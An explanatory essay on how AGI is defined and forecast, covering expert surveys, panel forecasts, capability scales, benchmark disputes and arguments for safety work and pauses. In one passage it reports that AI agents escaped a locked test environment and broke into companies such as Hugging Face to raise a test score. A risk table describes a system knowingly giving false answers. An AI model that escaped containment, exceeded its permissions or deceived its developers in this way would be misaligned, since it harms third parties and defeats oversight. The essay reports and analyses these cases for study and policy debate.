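Even with the same definition, the forecast depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, which put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away. The others estimated the probability for a given year, which put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had no grounds for preferring either form of the question, so they weighted the two equally and arrived at 2047.

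The gap has appeared in every survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, in which respondents forecast full automation of labour in 122 years. Respondents answered the newest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the newest survey's figures.

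| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, so researchers seem to have changed their minds about something real. The dates themselves are less reliable than this shift. About 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and, as Portfolio notes, employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate all the models of 2025 and 2026.

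Other surveys set a lower bar. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Requiring "every" task instead of "more than 90%" could push the forecast date back by decades if the last few tasks are the hardest. Such details are easily lost. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rightly warns about the 69-year gap, but describes high-level machine intelligence as being able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a far weaker condition than the one the respondents read.

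### Letting a panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as paying a person to do the same work.

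Nobody could test a system on every office occupation, so the institute asked for the probability that most of its panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The panellists can settle the question without a fixed list of tests, and they can notice if a system passes examinations but can't do the job. However, this makes the forecast partly about what future panellists will believe.

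In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected agreement in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both years are conditional on agreement, so the overall chance of AGI by then is below 50%. A person who held the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, on the same condition, so this person would reach an overall 50% in the late 2050s.

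Polls about future polls are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel's first results, originally presented panellists' estimates of the share of the panel that would later choose each scenario as the probabilities of those scenarios. Readers found the error, and the institute corrected it. If everyone expects three panellists in ten to choose the fastest scenario, the chance that it will win the vote may be close to zero. The AGI question avoids this problem because panellists directly estimate the probability of a majority. The institute's summary still describes AGI in a footnote as a system that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

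### Defining the event by its effects

Forecasters can also focus on the machine's effect on the world rather than its characteristics. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later forecasters made this easier to check by tying it to economic growth, for instance a world economy growing about ten times as fast as it does now.

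This definition doesn't involve tests of intelligence. It doesn't require generality either, because many bounded systems might together transform an economy. Journalists often blur the distinction between transformative AI and AGI. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian, treats them as the same thing.

The institute's panel has estimated the chance of something close to transformative AI. On a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, electricity is a technology of the century and agriculture a technology of the millennium. Experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching at least agriculture's level by 2040. Most of them expect AGI, by the institute's demanding definition, after 2040. The two forecasts need not conflict, since AI could change a great deal before it could do every office job.

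Effects make a poor warning because they come last. Economists dated the industrial revolution long after it had begun. A government that waited for growth figures to show that AI was transformative would find out too late to prepare.

### Putting a number on generality

"Levels of AGI", the scale on which Morris and colleagues placed other people's definitions, is an alternative to treating AGI as a single event. It rates performance and generality separately, so each level has a narrow and a general version.

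| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
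| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The cognitive tasks for the general levels include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone has deployed them, because deployment also depends on law and public acceptance. Their scale suits forecasters because "when will a system reach level 3?" is a better question than "when will AGI arrive?". But they did not supply the tests, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model that writes expert code but loses track of a long project belongs at level 1 or level 3.

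*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), which came from Hendrycks's group and which Marcus signed, does supply tests. Hendrycks and colleagues based them on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by finding which human mental abilities tend to go together. They gave each of ten broad abilities 10% of the total, so that their well-educated adult would score 100%, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

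| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A forecaster can learn more from the separate scores than from the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing what it learned, so a user had to explain the same project to it every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They chose to weight the abilities equally, much as Legg and Hutter chose a reference machine, and an employer or a neurologist might well choose different weights.

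The objection to all such scores predates both schemes. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is named after a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. It has rooms for particular kinds of thing, and a last door marked "everything else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compared this museum to two influential benchmarks, ImageNet for recognising pictures and GLUE for understanding language. Each was a finite collection assembled from what was available. ImageNet's best-known version, for example, has 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are breeds of dog. Researchers nevertheless treated progress on these benchmarks as progress towards general vision or language ability.

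Their complaint is about construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is named after, and it applies with some force to Hendrycks and colleagues. A short vocabulary test is a good indicator of a person's wider knowledge of language because the two are correlated in people. Nobody has shown that the same abilities are correlated in machines, and a model that solves olympiad problems but can't remember anything from the previous day suggests that they often aren't.

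A forecaster can partly answer this. A barometer is useful as long as it falls before most storms, even though it measures only air pressure. Similarly, a test score could predict the changes people care about without measuring general ability. But someone would have to check that it does, and until then we can't treat a forecast of the score as a forecast of those changes.

### The dispute over whether it has already happened

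If AGI is an event, people ought to be able to tell when it has occurred. In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California, San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that it already had. Their standard for general intelligence was breadth, with enough depth in each area. It didn't require perfection or universal competence, since no person excels at everything, and it didn't require a machine to think the way people do. They judged that current language models meet this standard, based partly on an experiment in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual person.

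Gary Marcus and other critics replied that a model can match people's answers without having the ability behind them, and that the models still fail on problems unlike those in their training. Both sides had access to the same models and much the same test results. They disagreed about whether a striking failure counts against generality or is merely comparable to a human blind spot, and more test scores would not settle that disagreement.

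A poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 shows the same split among people given the same definition. The news site Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, while 52.4% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and may not be typical, but seismologists don't disagree this much about whether an earthquake has already happened.

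Tests with exact scores have had problems too. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of puzzles that Chollet began, gives the player small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

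In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. They came from different "harnesses", the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation regards 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models and said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

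Both figures are defensible. OpenAI can fairly argue that people will use the model with its memory tools, which are comparable to a person's notes. Someone comparing models has good reason to give them all the same tools. But if a forecaster had asked in March when an AI system would score 95% on ARC-AGI-3, the answer would be "September 2026" or "not yet" depending on what the question said about harnesses, which few people would have thought to mention.

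### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the arrival of AGI would matter much as an event, even if everyone could recognise it. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast it with the first nuclear weapons. Nobody could dispute that the bomb worked, and its military consequences followed within weeks. A company's announcement that it had built AGI, they argue, would not immediately change anything for businesses, regulators or rival states.

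Their main reason is that a technology affects the economy as people adopt it, which usually takes decades. Firms have to find uses for it, reorganise their work, train staff and satisfy regulators. A definition based on economic impact can therefore identify AGI only in retrospect, while one based on ability identifies something that may have little impact for years. They add that ability depends on more than the model. Whether a system can do an accountant's job, for example, also depends on which files it may open and who answers for its errors. They also argue that a system's danger depends more on how much power people give it than on how able it is.

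Some forecasters accept much of this. HotNews.ro quotes Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the International AI Safety Report, on the enormous inertia of the real world. It also quotes Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI, who says that the term AGI made sense when systems could only play chess or Go but means less now that they are fairly general. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives, and notes that personal computers took about twenty years.

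Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest when applied to AI research. A company that builds a system able to do AI research can use it immediately, without having to persuade customers or satisfy many regulators. If the system then helps to build a better one, reaching that level of ability could have large consequences before the rest of the economy has adopted the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow experiments and limited computing power to hold this process back. Better measurement could help to resolve this factual disagreement.

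### Narrower events

Forecasters who think that AI research is the crucial case have increasingly stopped asking about AGI and ask about AI research directly. The best-known group is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI ends in disaster. Its members forecast a series of steps:

- An Automated Coder exists when, in the words of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a leading company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI to write software.
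- A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research as a whole.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate all white-collar work.

The definition of an Automated Coder replaces a judgement about intelligence with a choice that managers would easily understand. But it isn't quite a resolution criterion, because no company will ever face that choice, so an outsider would have to guess what the managers would do.

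Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. His group's forecasts moved much further in November. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that all of the group's forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Such AI is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute calls AGI, but the median answers of the institute's experts in the spring imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The slight difference in definitions cannot explain a disagreement that large.

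The group's main new evidence was a report by METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data because it could have helped competitors. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. thezvi found the forecasters' change of direction reasonable but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Narrowing the event has made it clearer what evidence to look for, but a few companies now hold that evidence and decide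 what to release.

Other narrow questions are easier to settle in public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

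Questions like this let people find out who forecasts well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to take early dates more seriously than most people did in 2025, though predicting test scores well doesn't guarantee predicting the automation of whole professions well.

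The forecasters also implicitly conceded part of Gebru's critique when they moved to narrower events. To have an event they could recognise, they had to name a task, such as writing software at an AI company, and someone for whom the system does it. An Automated Coder therefore has the beginnings of a scope, which AGI lacked.

### Expecting an event and choosing it

Unlike an earthquake, AGI will happen only if people build it, and the forecasts depend on assumptions about what those people will do. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines doing every task were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Kokotajlo's group assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company therefore can't justify building AGI by pointing to a forecast that AGI is coming, because the forecast is based on the assumption that companies like it will keep building.

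Forecasters rarely confuse predicting AGI with wanting it. Kokotajlo wrote in November that he was "scared, sad, and angry" about what he expected to happen in 2027. His group's update called for an industry-wide pause, which would make the group's dates wrong if it happened.

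## AGI as a reason for safety work

Kokotajlo is one of many people who study AGI for a living but don't want anyone to build it soon. They argue that companies are trying to build AGI whatever its critics think, and that a system that is both general and autonomous (able to act for long periods without a person approving each step) could do kinds of harm that single-task systems can't. If they are right, the concept of AGI is useful even if AGI itself has no good purpose.

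### The original case

Bostrom claimed in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that machines far more capable than people would raise ethical problems "quite distinct" from those of existing automation. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) explained the difference with a toaster. Its designers think about bread and a heating element but never consider cloth, which may catch fire if someone puts it in. The engineers of a nuclear reactor do the same job more thoroughly, and plan for failing valves and rising temperatures. The programmers of Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they knew the moves would tend towards a win, which the rules of chess define. An AGI would work in situations nobody had foreseen, without a similar set of rules to define success.

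An AGI's designers therefore could not list the safe actions in advance. They would have to require it to avoid any action with harmful consequences, which it could do only if it could foresee them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this sounds bad, and they imagine an engineer who has no idea whether his airplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium but assures everyone that the design is very safe.

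Gebru uses almost the same image, an all-purpose transport device, but concludes that nobody should build such a thing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that engineers need a new method, verifying what the system is trying to do, because they can't verify how it behaves in every situation. In effect, Bostrom and Yudkowsky want a property that stays the same across uses, like a resistor's rating. They don't say how to measure it, and they warn against mistaking hope for assurance.

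In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that disaster requires only a very competent machine and people who can't state completely what they want, even if the machine develops no desires of its own. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the means. Suppose a hospital wants a shorter waiting list. A scheduling program can only rearrange appointments, but a general system that can also write to patients and edit their records might discover that the list shrinks fastest when patients give up. Nobody would have thought to forbid this, and a more capable system would find more such methods.

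Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. He and three colleagues worked out one benefit in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the machine proposes the action and lets the user, who knows which case is true, veto it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does best by leaving the user in charge, whatever the action is. It gains nothing from doing so if it is certain what the user wants, and it gains less if the user often judges badly.

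In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that resembles Russell's problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The agents had a stated task, but it didn't keep them within bounds because they could choose their own means, and that danger was clear whether or not they counted as AGI.

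Russell also explains why he expects people to keep working on general-purpose AI. He calculates that if it raised everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, the extra income would have a present value of $13.5 quadrillion. He concludes that the momentum "appears unstoppable" and that researchers must ask what happens if they succeed. This is a good reason for academics to work on safety, since they can do little about the investment, but a weaker reason for a company to build AGI, because the company adds to the momentum.

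### How a laboratory defines the danger

Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is about "severe harm", meaning harm serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. For most risks, its researchers recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. For severe harm, they think fixing problems after they appear would be too late. They give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They concede that early precautions, based on little evidence, may turn out to be unnecessary or even harmful.

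The plan sorts the risks into four groups and addresses two of them.

| Risk | What happens | Does the plan address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm, such as a cyberattack on a power station | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by giving convincing answers that it has reason to treat as false | Yes |
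| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it, for instance by overloading a power line that needs repair | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | No |

The researchers chose the 99th percentile of skilled adults as their standard for AGI "for illustrative purposes". They say these dangers begin at no single level of ability, and the four groups apply to AI in general. In practice, they test for particular dangerous abilities and set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer adds safeguards or stops. The plan would therefore lose little without the term AGI. A developer can list some things an AGI must not help anyone do, even though nobody can list everything it would be for.

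The researchers leave mistakes out of the plan because they expect ordinary engineering, including testing, to deal with them. Gebru denies that it can do so for general systems. Whisper's invented passages in doctors' notes would count as mistakes, and they would not count as severe under the plan, which excludes any harm that happens regularly. By the same rule, a fatal crash of a self-driving car isn't severe either. The researchers do say that other risks matter, but their "AGI safety" does not cover everything needed to make an AGI safe for a patient or a passenger.

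### Build it carefully

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that AGI might be disastrous and decided to build it themselves. They reasoned that somebody would build it, and that the result would depend on who built it and how. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first.

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that developers can change the odds of disaster by how they train, inspect and restrict their models. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A careful company can also influence its rivals. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the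 practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In at least one public example, Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Amodei says the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but he admits that taking the lead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but he can't compare that record with a world in which Anthropic never existed.

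Careful building also has to address both misalignment and misuse, and reducing the first can increase the second. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an AGI that ignored human goals could be catastrophic, but one that faithfully served them would be a powerful weapon for anyone with bad goals. They think many current methods of making AI do what people want probably increase the risk of misuse. They say other methods could avoid this in principle, but that good governance is also essential. Calling an AGI "safe" therefore doesn't specify whose instructions it follows.

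### Do not build it, or not yet

Other people see the same dangers as a reason to stop development. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October and soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. Signatories included Russell, Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and politicians as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The text defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, so a signatory could consistently go on building a system as capable as an average office worker.

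The 2026 calls to "pace" AI were more modest. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research, in case they are ever needed. Nolan (2026) reported on the letter in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and thezvi reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must start improving their models more slowly. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting", and in November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants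 to lead the way*.

| Position | What should stop or slow | Main reason | When work could go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing yet, but governments should prepare the means | AI research may accelerate beyond human control | Now |
| Amodei | The rate at which companies improve their models | Safety work needs time to keep up | Now, but more slowly |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All development of superintelligence | Loss of freedom and control, possibly extinction | After scientific agreement and public support |
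| Gebru and Torres | All attempts to build AGI | Nobody can test a system without a defined task | Never, and developers should build bounded systems instead |

People who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* agree with Gebru that companies should not build the machine they are aiming for, but mostly for different reasons. Many signatories fear that it could do what its builders claim, which Gebru doubts. The signatories could accept superintelligence if scientists learned how to control it. But if Gebru is right about testing, scientists could never have good grounds for saying they had learned this, so the ban would be permanent. She also objects to the general-purpose models already on sale, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* does not address.

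The two sides do share a concern about power. The reasons given for a ban include economic disempowerment and the loss of civil liberties, and the demand for public support matches Gebru's insistence that companies should not decide such things alone.

### The charge that companies have co-opted safety

Gebru and Torres accuse the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". The phrase "safe AGI" implies that someone should build AGI and leaves only the question of how. A company can then claim that a product without a defined use serves humanity, and people who ask about its training data or errors seem to be missing the larger issue. Gebru discussed the subject in November 2026 on the podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, whose host, Duran (2026), asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme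 for seizing resources and consolidating power.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI safety field grew and how people who feared AGI became so influential. It describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examines four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in a campus group, find a job at an AI company through the community's career advice, and read safety research on its forums in the evenings. A fund set up by Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange also helped the field grow, supporting many of its organisations and projects in 2022 before the exchange went bankrupt.

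This history explains how the ideas spread, but the ideas could still be right. Cancer researchers also have career programmes, prizes and wealthy donors. The fear predates the community, which Ahmed and colleagues date from the early 2000s. Russell quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a similar 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

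A closed community can fail to notice its errors, because the people who choose the questions also judge the answers and hire one another. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, a news site that takes extreme risks from AI seriously, suggests that researchers who left academia's problems behind may also have lost some of its strengths. This insularity is a reason to have outsiders check the field's claims.

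The bluntest reply to the critics is Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on Astral Codex Ten, which argues that the warnings are sincere. In the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, put at least a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Hinton and Bengio are alarmed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Several people left OpenAI or Anthropic to warn the public, and some gave up or risked shares worth millions. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic.

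The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because few of the invited researchers replied, and worried ones may have been more likely to. But together with the resignations, it makes coordinated deception very unlikely. That doesn't answer Gebru and Torres, because their charge doesn't require anyone to lie. A founder who sincerely fears extinction may still find that talking about it attracts investors and leaves less time for questions about doctors' notes.

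There are also commercial interests on both sides of the debate over AI warnings. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not reduce the leading companies' commercial advantage, a position that suits Anthropic's interests as one of those companies. Johnston (2026) claims in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. Asking who profits therefore can't settle whether the warnings are true.

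A fairer test of the charge is whether safety language commits a company to anything outsiders can check. OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity fails this test. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators does better, because the evaluators can report incidents and broken commitments. But they will mostly check the company against its own list of dangers, and Gebru objects partly to what such lists omit.

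One remedy is to define "safety" more broadly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simple view that any research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They note that people in the field often use the term more narrowly. On their view, *Gender Shades* was safety research, and a company that ignored such work could not claim to take safety seriously.

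### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Critics have called the fear of superintelligence a distraction since at least 2015, when The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reported that many prominent researchers saw Bostrom's views that way. The people who made the original case also discussed ordinary harms. Bostrom and Yudkowsky open their paper with a mortgage program that discriminates against black applicants, and Russell lists surveillance, bias and inequality before he turns to general-purpose AI. But these passages don't show whether the fear of superintelligence draws public attention away from such harms.

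Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

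This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about institutions, where some resources are limited. A newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee has limited hours, and a foundation that funds research on extinction can't spend the same money on auditing welfare software. Erich Grunewald examined some of these resources in 2023 for the Effective Altruism Forum, a site whose readers mostly take extreme risks seriously. He looked at new policies, internet searches, the followings of prominent critics, and the funding of groups that work on present harms, and found no sign that attention to extinction had reduced any of them. He considered none of this evidence conclusive, and it can't show how much funding those groups would have received without that attention.

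More recently, the two concerns seem to have reinforced each other. In a September 2026 discussion on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that public anger about data centres had merged with fear of uncontrolled agents after the Hugging Face break-in. She said the American left had long distrusted safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies, but that much of this distrust had faded. This is one observer's impression, but if one concern crowded out the other, we would expect the opposite.

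### Warnings that helped to found the companies

The people who warned about AGI also helped to create the companies now building it, and the founders have said so. Legg said in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. They announced OpenAI in December. In 2023 Altman said that Yudkowsky, who has spent most of his career warning about AGI, had helped DeepMind to find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

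Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought they could build AI more responsibly. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

These statements are good evidence that fear of AGI was one of the founders' motives and that it helped them attract money and talent. They don't show that it was the main motive, since a person can fear a technology and also want to be rich, famous or first. They also don't show how much sooner AGI will arrive because of the warnings, if it arrives at all. Google was already spending heavily on AI, so somebody would probably have built large language models anyway, perhaps some years later.

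The history doesn't show that the warnings were false either. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but the physicists were right that a bomb was possible, and their warning helped to start the American programme that built one.

The founders' argument has the same weakness. The claim that somebody will build AGI could have been true without them, so the argument isn't strictly circular. But every company founded on that claim makes it more likely to come true and gives the next founder a better reason to start another. Altman pointed to Google in 2015, and a founder today can point to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A single company that stopped now might only lose its place to a less careful rival, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. The employees who signed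 the July letter said much the same about their own employers, so they asked a government to help slow all of them together.

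## Can a system with no fixed use be tested for safety?

A government that helped AI companies slow down together would have to decide when each company could proceed. An obvious condition is that the company first shows that its model is safe. Gebru and Torres argue that no one could show this for a model without a defined task, and the rest of their argument against AGI depends on that claim.

### What a scope gives a tester

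Makers of self-driving cars write down the conditions in which a car may drive itself, and call them its operational design domain. In 2021, German regulators approved a Mercedes-Benz system that could take over on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Outside those conditions, a person had to drive.

Mercedes's engineers therefore knew which situations to sample, and they could record as many motorway traffic jams as they needed. They didn't have to show that the system could handle a roundabout full of cyclists. They could also build and test a check that prompts the driver to take over when the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for.

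The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed using the same idea for AI in general. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she observes that most AI audits examine a system's general properties without asking where people will use it. She writes that the lack of an operational design domain has made evaluating the risk of general models "intractable", because they have too many applications, each with its own dangers. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

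Khlaaf would have assessors describe each use of a model: its field, the people who use it or are subject to its decisions, where something could go wrong, the groups it might treat unfairly, and the data and equipment at stake. They would then look for hazards in that description and rate each by its probability and severity. In a hospital's discharge letters, a wrong dose in one letter in 10,000 may matter more than a spelling mistake in one letter in ten. If the same model wrote film reviews, the hazards would be different.

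This supports Gebru's claim about the model as a whole, but it also suggests that assessors can examine one intended use at a time. A model could pass for writing discharge letters and fail for triage. Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to assume that assessors must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

Engineers who write safety-critical software analyse the code as well as running it, and sometimes prove that it is correct. These methods work because a program's design determines what it does. Khlaaf points out that a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so people mostly have to test the model by running it.

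### How much three thousand trials can show

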